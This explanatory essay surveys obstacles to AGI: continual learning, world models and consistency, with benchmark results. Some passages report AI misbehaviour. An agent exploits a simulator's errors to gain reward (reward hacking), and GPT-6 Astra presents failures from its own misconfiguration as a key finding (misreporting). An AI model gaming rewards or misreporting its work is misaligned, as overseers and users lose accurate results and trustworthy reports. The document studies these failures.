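The grading may also make the scores too low. The automatic grader agreed with people on 96.86% of checklist items. If its errors were independent, it would grade all 27 items on a typical checklist correctly only about 42% of the time (0.9686²⁷). One mistaken "fail" is enough to fail good work, while bad work passes only if the grader misses every fault.

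The exam's clearest finding is how much the harness affects scores. Six models took the exam in both Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, two harnesses that store and reuse experience differently. In the second trial, with the same weights, they passed an average of 28.2% of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. The difference is about twice the median benefit of feedback and a retry, although the agents in Hermes-Agent also processed nearly twice as much text. Newer models did not always score higher. In Hermes-Agent, Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 33.7% of levels and its successor passed 30.7%.

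No system could change its weights, so the exam tests only notes and skills. A low score could mean that agents need to learn by updating their weights or, equally, that they need a better harness.

### Agents that revise their own memory

If the harness matters this much, agents might gain a lot by improving it themselves. Yu and colleagues built Recuris to do this. It keeps a list of unfinished goals, supplies skills when the agent needs them, and marks a goal as done only when a response from the software confirms it. After a batch of failures, a separate agent reads the logs, decides which part of the memory system was at fault, and rewrites that part. A fixed set of tests determines whether the change stays.

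The researchers developed one such memory on a mid-sized model and gave it unchanged to stronger models. In simulated customer service for a shop, the memory raised GPT-5.6 Sol's task completion rate from 58% to 76% and Claude Opus 5's from 72% to 88%. Four models showed no measurable benefit from the same software when the memory started empty, so the gains came from what the system had learned.

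Most of the benefit came from keeping track of unfinished work. On the mid-sized model, adding the skills to the list of goals gained only 1.5 more points. The unaided agent made no change in 42% of the tasks that required changing the shop's records. Sometimes it agreed on a return with the customer but never entered it.

Revising the memory repeatedly did not keep improving results. In one run, the gain in success on unseen tasks over the starting memory was 10.5 points after the first round and 17.4 after the second, but it fell to 9.3 with the final version. Another run stopped improving after its second round.

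Recuris helped much less on Terminal-Bench, a set of computing tasks that have little in common. The agent solved 30 of 87 tasks with a single attempt and 51 with up to four attempts. When it could also revise its memory between attempts, it solved 53, so nearly all of the improvement came from the extra attempts. The Continual Learning Exam has no control that allows an extra attempt without memory revision, so some or all of its 5.3-point gain could also come from the extra attempt.

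Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Recursa*, had the same model do the tasks and rewrite the instructions, skills and memory, instead of using a separate reviser. They tested the system on questions about a fictional law firm's files, using 100 that played no part in the learning. An answer counted only if it met every requirement.

| Version of the system | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
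|---|---|---|
| No learning | 30% | 35% |
| Studied the files and set itself practice tasks | 33% | 34% |
| Also learned from 150 training tasks, one learner | 43% | 37% |
| Also learned from 150 training tasks, several learners | 55% | 46% |

Studying the files shortened the agents' searches but made little difference to the results. Most of the gain came from working on training tasks with feedback, especially when several learners divided the tasks and merged what they found. The 55% figure is from the second of five rounds. It was 48% after the first, so the size of the gain depends partly on which round is used.

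Both projects describe their systems as recursive, and in a loose sense they are, since each revision affects the experience that leads to the next. But neither shows that U improved. In Recuris, the agent that rewrites the memory and the tests that a change must pass both stay fixed. Recursa stores reflections on how its learning went, which could make it a better learner, but Zhu and colleagues did not compare its old and new learning procedures. Both projects do show that agents can retain useful lessons without any change to their weights. Agents that rewrite their own code can alter more of U.

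### Does AI need to learn in its weights?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning was a "huge huge problem" that researchers would not solve within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed that it was a major bottleneck. But Amodei said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Transformer, which reports these remarks, adds that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The agents that took the exam that October still ran on frozen weights.

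Others doubt that the problem needs a special solution. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects larger systems to end up with something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the more modest claim that AI would transform the world even if it never learned continually. Mowshowitz and Patel could both be right, because AI can have an enormous effect on the economy without being able to learn every job.

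*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that a model might learn from notes without changing its weights, much as engineers achieved flight without copying the flapping of wings. Notes may be enough if the model can hold hundreds of pages in its context, fetch more when needed and manage what it keeps. But the essay adds that a model reading notes probably recombines concepts it already has, whereas training can give it new ones.

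Much depends on whether people or agents can write down what they learn from experience. The rule about the timber yard fits in a sentence, but someone who read a sommelier's notes would still have to taste a lot of wine to learn to tell two vintages apart.

The successful tests of notes have mostly involved lessons of the timber-yard kind. Recuris taught agents to finish what they had agreed to do. Recursa taught one model that a "no-shop" clause, which stops a company from seeking other buyers, may appear in a contract under the heading "Exclusivity". The experiment with Manchu and Kalamang is closer to the sommelier's case, and updating the weights helped there. This gives Patel's side some support, but only from one experiment on a model much smaller than commercial models.

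A company can also retrain periodically, collecting a year of its agents' work and training the next model on it. This updates the weights from experience, but only in batches. That may be good enough for a job that changes slowly. The building firm would still depend on notes between retrainings, because it takes on new suppliers every month.

### Could AI research do without it?

An AI system could speed up AI research, which is all premise 4 requires, even if it never learned to be a sommelier. Notes and retraining also suit AI research better than most other work, because it produces code, training logs, test scores and papers. A new agent can read what the last one did, run the code and check the result. The laboratory owns these records and can train its next model on them.

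But agents would have to rely more on notes as research got faster. Suppose a laboratory produces 100 findings a month that its agents need to know, writes up each in 500 words, and trains a new model every three months. Just before each new model arrives, 300 findings are missing from the current model's weights. The notes on them total 150,000 words, which fit easily in a context window of a million tokens. If research then speeds up fourfold but training does not, the backlog grows to 1,200 findings and 600,000 words, which would take up most of the window. The agents would increasingly depend on retrieval, with all its weaknesses. So the loop might start without continual learning but benefit from it more and more, unless the laboratory also finds a way to retrain its models faster.

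Written records also leave things out. Researchers rarely explain why they didn't try an idea, and some of their judgement may be as hard to write down as the sommelier's. Zhao and colleagues rank learning abilities in five tiers, each of which includes the abilities below it. They place current agents in the first tier, with signs of the second. An agent in the fourth can adapt to unfamiliar fields and design its own investigations, and one in the fifth can also choose which problems to study.

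If the ranking is right, fully automated research is far above what agents can do now. But the ranking is a proposal, and no experiment has shown that abilities must arrive in this order. Agents already speed up parts of AI research even though they fail most of the exam's ladders. Continual learning is more likely to be necessary for the remaining parts, such as choosing problems or mastering newly invented techniques at a reasonable cost.

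### Safety tests on a system that keeps changing

Companies test a model before they release it, assuming that customers will use the same system. The computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out at Davos in January 2026 that if models keep learning after release, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore".

Notes already weaken that assumption. Recuris's memory changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one test by 18 points without altering its weights, and a stored instruction could also affect whether an agent asks before making a payment. Someone who tested the model with an empty memory would miss these effects. But a company can read the notes, delete a bad one and run the tests again. If thousands of customers each had a copy that learned in its weights, the company would have no text to check and would have to keep testing every copy as long as that copy kept learning.

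## World models: what they add and how they fail

Memory lets an agent use what has already happened, but to choose between plans it also has to predict their results. A world model makes those predictions. Hassabis counts world models among the gaps between present AI and AGI. An agent that could try out its plans in a world model before acting might need much less practice. The term "world model" has at least three meanings, and how much one would help AI improve itself depends on which kind it is.

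### Three meanings of the term

A learned simulator is a network that receives a picture, such as one of a glass near the edge of a table, and an action, such as a push, and generates pictures of what follows. Google DeepMind's Genie works this way. In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, one of its researchers explains that no game engine runs in the background, yet a user who bumps into a ball will see it roll away.

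"World model" can also mean an internal representation that researchers infer from an agent's behaviour. A household robot that always moves glasses away from table edges must have learned something about falling, even if no part of it makes predictions.

Other researchers use "world model" to mean an explicit theory, such as Newton's law of gravitation, which explains both the glass's fall and the Moon's orbit. A simulator might draw a convincing fall without containing anything like this law. But a robot couldn't use the law alone to predict what the broken glass will look like.

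The term "world model" covers so much that Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks it has come to stand for everything current AI lacks, according to a feature by 蒋 (2026), *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that even an agent's policy can count as containing a model of the world.

Hassabis mostly uses "world model" to mean something like a simulator, which an agent could use to plan. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, takes a similar view. Its model *Atlas* (2026) generates imagined scenes and reconstructs real ones from photographs, partly so that robots can practise in them.

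Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief scientist at Meta, thinks a true agent must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions, and he regards large language models as a dead end. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI. But he also thinks that predicting pixels is the wrong problem, a view he repeated at a computer-vision conference that the Chinese site 雷峰网 covered in *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*.

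LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One part of the network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and another part predicts the next list from the current one and the action. If a robot is driving past a tree, the list can record where the trunk is and leave out how every leaf moves. Training needs a safeguard, because the network could otherwise predict perfectly by giving every image the same list.

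### Training inside a learned simulator

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) taught an agent called Dreamer 4 to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without letting it play the game. They trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, including the players' keyboard and mouse actions.

A network first learned to simulate the game by predicting each new frame from the earlier frames and the player's actions. It then learned to predict what a human would do next on a given task and whether the player had completed the task. The agent then practised inside this simulator. Starting from a real moment in the recordings, it chose an action, the simulator generated the next frame, and the cycle repeated. Each simulated sequence received a score based on predicted task completion, and training made the actions that did better than expected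 more probable.

In 1,000 hour-long test games in the real Minecraft, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron one 29% of the time, and found diamonds 0.7% of the time. This is poor by human standards, since experienced players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond, but Dreamer 4 had never played the real game before the test. An agent built on Google's Gemma 3 and trained only to imitate recorded players made an iron pickaxe in 11% of its games.

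The simulator needed surprisingly few records of which buttons the players pressed. When Hafner and colleagues trained it on all the video but only 100 hours of these actions, it scored at least 85% as well as it did with all the actions on two measures of how closely its frames matched the real ones. The internet has plenty of video without recorded actions, so a simulator of many other activities might learn mostly from that.

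This method could become a loop. An agent acts in the real environment and records what happens, the recordings improve the simulator, and the agent gets better by training in the improved simulator, then collects more recordings. Dreamer 4 completes only part of this loop, because it learned from a fixed set of recordings and never trained on its own games.

*SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent built on Google's Gemini model that plays three-dimensional games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. The team placed it in ASKA, a Viking survival game that it had not trained on. One copy of Gemini could suggest tasks, another watched each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100, and the agent trained on the scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks, the agent passed fewer than a quarter at first. It eventually passed them all, with a higher average score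 than experienced human players.

The same scorer trained and graded the agent, so some of this gain could have come from the agent learning what it scored highly. A separate test makes it unlikely that this explains the whole gain. When people gave instructions to an agent that had practised on Gemini's suggested tasks, it got much further through the game than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

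The SIMA Team then repeated the exercise inside Genie 3. The agent practised in generated city scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, and its scores often rose by 25 points or more. It also improved on most tasks in generated natural scenes, where it had not practised. But Genie 3 produced both sets of scenes, so the agent may have learned quirks they share. Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games, was open-minded about whether such skills would carry over to robots. In comments relayed in NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, he said that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games".

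Google DeepMind (2025) says that SIMA 2's experience can help train the next version of the agent. But an agent can't improve a simulator by practising inside it. The simulator Genie 4, announced in October (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, *Genie 4*, 2026) and opened to subscribers in November (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026), adds sound, more advanced physics and more natural human movement. If Genie makes dropped glasses bounce instead of break, every recording from Genie will show them bouncing. The correction has to come from outside the simulator, either from a real game or, much more slowly, from a robot handling a real glass.

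If outside data improved the simulator, the process could be recursive, because the agent learns by practicing in the simulator, which makes the simulator part of the system that does the improving. Researchers could test whether the simulator had improved by training identical agents, some in the old simulator and some in the new, and comparing their performance in the real environment.

### How errors grow with the length of a plan

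Even a small chance of error at each step can make a long forecast unreliable. If a simulator predicts each step correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that a 50-step forecast is right throughout is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

| Steps in the forecast | Chance that every step is right, at 98% per step | At 99.8% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 36% | 90% |
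| 200 | 2% | 67% |

A forecast can be wrong in some detail and still be useful, so what usually matters is how far wrong it makes the agent's estimate of a plan's value. A standard result, the simulation lemma, puts a limit on this. Let ε be the most by which the simulator can misjudge the probability of any outcome of a single step. Each step adds at most ε to the error already there, so after t steps the simulator misjudges the probability of any situation by at most tε. If the agent can earn between 0 and 1 point at each step, the error in its expected total over H steps is at most

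0 + ε + 2ε + … + (H − 1)ε = εH(H − 1)/2

With ε = 0.02, a ten-step plan could be misjudged by up to 0.9 points out of 10, and a 50-step plan by up to 24.5 points out of 50. Making the plan five times as long makes the possible error about 27 times as large.

This is a worst case. Many errors cancel out or make no difference, and an agent that observes the real world after every step can correct its plan. That is how Dreamer 4 copes with a task that takes people about 24,000 actions, even though its simulator stays consistent for only 9.6 seconds. The agent never has to forecast a whole game because each imagined sequence starts from a real recorded moment, it learns a separate estimate of the rewards that would come after the sequence ends, and it sees the real game during the test.

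LeCun's type of model also does worse on longer tasks. In *LeWAM*, Balestriero (2026) trained a JEPA to predict the next compressed state and propose actions at the same time. To plan, the model proposes several actions, predicts the result of each and picks the best. It succeeded on 89.7% of tasks that involve touching and moving objects, up from 28.6% for earlier JEPAs, and it planned 32 times as fast. On long tasks, it succeeded only 46.2% of the time, up from 10.9%. The two sets of tasks may differ in more than length, so growing errors may not be the only reason for the gap.

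### How an agent exploits a simulator's mistakes

An agent trained in a simulator can also learn to seek out errors that raise its reward. Hafner and colleagues had a person try building tasks in Oasis, an earlier simulator of Minecraft. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis filled in large structures that the player hadn't built. An agent rewarded for finished houses in Oasis could learn to place a few blocks and wait for the rest to appear. It would score highly in the simulator but fail to build a house in the real game.

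Training reinforces whatever actions score well, and an action can score well because it is good or because the simulator is wrong about it. The agent can therefore learn to exploit the simulator's errors without understanding that it is cheating.

Using more computing power to search more plans makes this worse unless the simulator also improves. If 100 plans are each worth 10 points, but the simulator's estimates vary around 10 with a standard deviation of one point, the plan with the highest estimate will on average look about 2.5 points better than it is. With 10,000 such plans, the gap grows to about 3.9 points.

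Dreamer 4 has several guards against this. The part of the network that predicts the next frame doesn't receive the agent's task as input. Otherwise it might learn that players looking for diamonds tend to find them, and generate diamonds because the agent is looking for them. It also learns from a broad sample of play, because training it mostly on successful clips would make its predictions too optimistic. Finally, the agent is penalized for departing too far from what human players do.

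That last guard, staying close to human behaviour, avoids many of the simulator's mistakes because the simulator is most reliable where people have already played. But it also counts against any strategy that no human has tried, even a brilliant one. The agent can find out whether such a strategy works only by trying it in the real environment. A failure there is valuable because it supplies data on exactly the situation that the simulator got wrong.

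### Must a general agent have a world model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good at a wide enough range of long tasks, its choices contain a model of its environment, whether or not anyone built one in. Such an agent therefore can't work the way the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in the early 1990s. He argued that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent agent could simply react to what it senses.

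The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the probabilities governing it don't change. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. The theorem also assumes that the agent's success rate on every goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible rate, so an agent with δ = 0.1 succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent.

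Now let P be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state. By observing only what the agent chooses to do, someone can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. For example, a robot could be told to push a door 100 times and aim for one of two outcomes, either that the door sticks at most 30 times or that it sticks more often than that. A competent robot will choose the more likely outcome. If it switches from one option to the other as the threshold passes 30, the door probably sticks about 30% of the time. The robot's choices therefore reveal an estimate of how often the door sticks, even though it makes no explicit prediction.

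If the door sticks half the time and δ is 0.1, the formula guarantees an estimate within 25 percentage points for goals of ten steps and within 7.5 points for goals of 100. An agent that can handle longer tasks must therefore have a more accurate model. The guarantee is less useful for rare events. If the door comes off its hinges once in 1,000 pushes, the permitted error at 100 steps is 0.47 points, nearly five times the true probability, so an agent could meet the theorem's standard with a model in which the door never comes off.

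Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have such a model. They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states. Their agents failed some goals completely, which broke the assumptions, but the method still recovered a fairly accurate model. The recovered model improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

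The theorem implies that world models are necessary, as Hassabis and LeCun say, at least for general agents in environments of this kind. But a world model doesn't have to be a separate breakthrough that comes first, because training on enough long tasks may produce one. So the theorem doesn't support LeCun's view that language models are a dead end, though it doesn't refute it either, because it leaves open whether training a language model can produce such a capable agent.

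### Good predictions from a wrong theory

A system can predict well without having learned the theory that explains its predictions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns. The model predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems that were not in its training data.

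The researchers then tested whether the network had learned the law of gravity. They trained it further on a few examples to predict the force on a planet. If it already represented masses and distances, it should have learned to do this quickly, but its predictions were poor. The researchers also applied it to five large samples of solar systems and used a program to search for the formula behind its answers. They got five different laws, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the mass of one body, through the cosine of a cosine. A comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly found the right law every time.

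Experiments with the board game Othello gave a similar result. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always proposed legal moves. But when trained to reconstruct the board, they often got it wrong in ways that didn't change which moves were legal. They had learned enough about the board to continue the game. Networks that relied less on the true board also did worse at new tasks, such as working out which player had more pieces.

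These findings are compatible with the theorem because the two papers use different standards for a world model. Richens and colleagues require accurate probabilities for what happens next, which the orbit network predicts very well. Vafa and colleagues also want the model to help with new questions. This difference matters when circumstances change. 蒋 describes a 2024 experiment in which a language model trained on New York taxi directions gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour.

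The network's design may partly explain the failure. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with unrelated codes, so it had to learn which bins were next to each other. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) revisited the planets with three changes, which included giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and adding noise to its training examples so that it would tolerate its own small errors.

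With these two changes, the network fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. The third change limited its input to the most recent positions. A network given a long stretch of the orbit can simply continue the curve, but with very little history it has to compute how the planet's motion is changing. With this third change, the network came to represent the gravitational force.

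So generic networks can find the right theory, at least for simple orbits around a fixed sun. But the researchers knew from Newton's law that the current position and the previous one are enough to predict the next. In a field without a known theory, nobody could be sure which restriction to impose. The result also complicates the idea that closing one gap helps with the others, because here a shorter memory led to a better theory.

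### What would a better world model do for AI research?

A simulator of kitchens and streets would be very useful to a robot, but a researcher couldn't use it to predict whether a new training method will work. Practice in simulated worlds doesn't automatically make a model better at research either. After its training on games, SIMA 2 scored 15% lower than the original Gemini model on a mathematics test, 20% lower on a science test and 8% lower on a coding test. The SIMA Team considers these losses modest, and Gemini could hardly play the games without the training, but the gains in games did not carry over to mathematics. A breakthrough in simulating the physical world could therefore matter a great deal for general intelligence while doing little to start recursive self-improvement.

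AI research depends more on predicting how a change to the way a model learns will affect its performance after training. Testing each change with a training run is expensive. A system that could forecast the result would be a world model of AI research.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas, ten of which work, and can identify those ten only by testing. It needs ten experiments, on average, for each success. Now suppose a forecasting system recommends eight of the ten good ideas and 18 of the 90 bad ones. The laboratory runs those 26 experiments and gets eight successes, or about one for every three experiments. With the same chips, it makes discoveries about three times as fast, as long as it has enough ideas to test. A perfect forecaster could raise the rate tenfold at most, because each success would still take one experiment.

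Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems can already sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed and which next steps are worth taking. This directly supports premise 4, because better forecasts make the next round of research more productive. Such forecasting doesn't require an understanding of physical events, such as a glass falling.

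Forecasts are most valuable when they let a laboratory learn about a large model from a small one. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and better methods might reduce the need for large experiments. But some ideas may work on small models and fail on large ones, and nobody knows how often this happens.

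Such a forecaster could fail like the transformer in the orbit experiments, which predicted orbits without learning the law of gravity. The forecaster might fit thousands of past training runs almost perfectly and still be wrong about a new kind of network. Breakthroughs resemble past data the least, so the forecasts would be least reliable for the most important ideas. A laboratory that had AI generate 10,000 ideas and tested only those with the best forecasts would also tend to pick ideas the forecaster had overrated.

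The remedy is to run the experiments and learn from the errors. This can be quick for small models, because the whole experiment runs on a computer. Large training runs can take three months or more, so a laboratory that did one at a time would get about four results a year to correct its full-scale forecasts.

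## Consistency: why a high average is not dependable general ability

In late 2025, the mathematician Hannah Fry asked Hassabis on Google DeepMind's podcast why models that win medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad still make basic mistakes in school mathematics. Hassabis said this was one of the main things to fix before AGI. He expected a general intelligence to be "consistent across the board", but said the models of the time worked at PhD level on some problems, worked below high-school level on others, and couldn't play a decent game of chess.

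Hassabis suggested several causes of this inconsistency. Models receive text in chunks rather than individual letters, so they may miscount the letters in a word. The way software divides up an image can cause similar mistakes. Models had begun to spend time reasoning before answering, but he put them only about halfway to using that time well, for instance to double-check their work. A model also computes how probable each next word is, but these probabilities don't measure how confident it should be in a whole statement, so it sometimes gives an answer when the right response is "I don't know."

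Hassabis thought researchers could fix such faults one at a time "and then you can see what's left". Premise 5 of the argument for compounding is the more optimistic claim that gains in some domains will spread to the others until performance is consistent.

### Four kinds of consistency

An AI agent at a veterinary clinic could be inconsistent in four ways. Its ability could be uneven across domains, so that it writes excellent letters to pet owners but misreads X-rays. It could be unstable over repeated attempts, calculating a cat's dose correctly nine times and getting the same calculation wrong the tenth. It could be unstable under rewording, giving the right advice when an owner writes that the dog "won't eat" and the wrong advice when the dog "is off its food". It could also lack endurance over long tasks, handling any single appointment well but losing track of which animal is which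 by the end of the day.

A system can have any of these faults without the others. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines many test results into one index, which Lee breaks down by field in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first in a test of 206 tasks from 11 fields but was still bad at software engineering. This gap between mathematics and software engineering is much milder than the contrast that puzzled Fry, because both companies' models are strong in both fields.

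People are not perfectly consistent either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people and language models short problems about everyday causes and effects, then changed one word so that the correct answer changed. Both groups often failed to adjust. In one problem, the correct answer was that the soup got "colder", which both people and models tended to miss. Inattention and guessing can't fully explain the people's errors, because people who got a question wrong once were nearly four times as likely to get it wrong again.

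### What would count as AGI-level consistency?

Hassabis's phrase "consistent across the board" needs a more exact meaning before anyone can test for it. The definition below is a proposal, not an established standard. Testers would first draw up a broad list of fields and, for each one, a set of unpublished tasks that trained people of ordinary ability do well. A system would have AGI-level consistency if it matched those people in every field, and continued to match them when the testers

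1. repeated each task ten times,
2. reworded it without changing its meaning, and
3. extended it to a project that takes a person a week.

The test compares the system with people working under the same conditions, because people would also fail a standard of no errors. The system has to pass in its weakest field because an average can hide a serious failure. For example, a system that scores 99% in nine fields and 40% in the tenth averages 93%. The tasks have to be unpublished because developers can train a model on published ones.

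A company that replaces its vet and its lawyer with the same AI system needs that system to be dependable at both jobs, even though the vet never had to draft a contract. This is why it is reasonable to expect the system to pass in every field, although no single person could.

Others would call a system AGI even if it didn't meet this requirement. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, described Claude Fable 5.2 as almost AGI, or "jagged AGI". If the term is used that way, AGI could arrive while premise 5 is still false.

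### How small errors add up over a long task

A long task gives a system many chances to fail. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and any error ruins the result, it completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the probability rises to about 90%. The two agents would score almost the same on a test of single steps, despite this large difference on long tasks.

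The same multiplication makes long forecasts in a simulator unreliable, but an agent doing real work can often go back and fix a mistake. Let *e* be the chance of an error at each step and *d* the share of errors that the agent notices and repairs. Checking has a cost too, since the agent may "correct" something that was already right. Let *f* be the chance that it spoils a good step in this way. The chance that a step ends up wrong is then

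e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

| What the agent does | Chance that a step ends up wrong | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 1% | 37% |
| Repairs nine errors in ten | 0.1% | 90% |
| The same, but spoils one good step in 200 | 0.6% | 55% |
| The same, but spoils one good step in 100 | 1.1% | 33% |

If an agent repairs nine out of ten of its errors, the effect is the same as making a tenth as many. But if its checking also spoils one good step in 100, the agent would do better not to check at all. Some errors also can't be undone. The clinic's agent can correct a prescription while it is still a draft, but not after the cat has taken the tablets.

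All these figures assume that errors are independent, but real errors often share a cause. Suppose an agent misunderstands the instructions on one project in 50, gets half the steps of that project wrong, and makes no other errors. It still averages 99% per step, but it completes 98% of its projects instead of the 37% expected if errors were independent. An agent's score on short tasks is therefore not enough to work out how dependable it is on long ones, which have to be tested directly.

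Shared causes help the agent in that example, but they make checking much less effective. If three models each get a question right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 97% of the time. If they all fail on the same questions, the vote is right only 90% of the time. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* found that apparently odd failures on particular questions recurred across different models, so models resemble the second case more than one would hope. An agent that reviews its own work is even less likely to catch its errors, because whatever led it to misread the instructions may lead it to misread them again.

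### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Most tests of AI measure how hard a problem a model can solve. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how dependably models solve easy ones. In one question, the model looks at a picture of coffee mugs and counts those in the foreground with no steam rising from them. In another, it names the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

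The Google researchers wrote a set of starting questions and kept only those that were simple, that people could solve without special knowledge, and that would make a model's failure look absurd. At least one of five recent models also had to get the question wrong at least once in four tries. Each question they kept has three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout, making a family of four (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The finished exam has 544 questions in 136 families.

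The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and given four tries, they could solve every family of question variants. But when they had to answer every variant correctly on every try, their average fell to 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. The least reliable of the 18 could solve nearly every family but did so consistently for fewer than one in five.

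The errors also share causes. If 3% of answers were wrong at random, a model would answer all four of a family's questions correctly four times each in only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of families. The best models do so in 86%, so their errors must be concentrated in certain families.

Many of these families involve pictures. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. This fits Hassabis's suggestion that some mistakes begin with the way a model takes in an image. If a model's internal description of the mugs leaves out the steam, reasoning longer about that description won't recover the missing detail.

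Kelly and colleagues deliberately selected questions that a model had got wrong, so the best models' 14% failure rate on the exam can't be taken as their failure rate on ordinary easy tasks. They also required only that most people could do the tasks, not that people never got them wrong. And models are getting easy text questions wrong less often. SimpleBench, a collection of over 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, once carried the claim that ordinary people beat every model on it. Nine people had averaged 83.7%, against 81.9% for Claude Fable. SimpleBench's makers have since crossed out the claim.

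### Professional work

Exam questions have short answers, whereas a job requires a person to gather information, use several tools and decide when the result is good enough. Epoch AI tested models on its own work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about the information a new employee would get, and it attempted each task once without help, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

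Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, satisfying 65% of the items on Epoch's checklists, but this doesn't mean they could do 65% of the job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every submission if a person had handed it in. The items the models satisfied may also have been the easier ones. For instance, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into usable experiments.

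A single mistake can spread through a project. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The agent had evidence of the mistake but still based its conclusion on the failed runs, so *d* in the earlier formula was zero for this error.

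Epoch repeated the study with six newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of them met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on this work and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of test scores. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, though, models tended to settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. That preference is a serious problem if models are to check their own work, because they will correct few of their mistakes.

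The Remote Labor Index, which covers a wider range of jobs, tests agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. It measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. When Scale AI reported the first results in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. That is a large improvement in 13 months, but the best system still fails on more than half the projects.

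Almost half of the 2025 failures were below a professional standard, and more than a third were incomplete or unusable, such as a video cut short or an empty folder. A better agent could avoid many of the incomplete or unusable submissions by checking its files before sending them. Poor quality is harder to fix, because the agent has to recognise that its work is poor.

A system can also be dependable at one level of difficulty but fail most of the time at a higher one. Mantell and Stewart describe a test on *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game that requires long stretches of unaided play. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty, where GPT-6 Astra won 98%. At the hardest setting, it won 17%, while the best human players win about 85%. Endurance alone can't explain the gap, since the agent plays the same game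 through the same screen at both settings.

### Measures that go to infinity

Some measures of reliability make progress look more dramatic than it is. Engineers often use the mean time between failures, which for an agent could be the average number of tasks it completes per mistake. An agent that is right 99% of the time makes one mistake per 100 tasks, compared with one per 1,000 at 99.9% and one per 10,000 at 99.99%. At 100%, the mean time between failures becomes infinite, even though accuracy is only one percentage point higher than at 99%.

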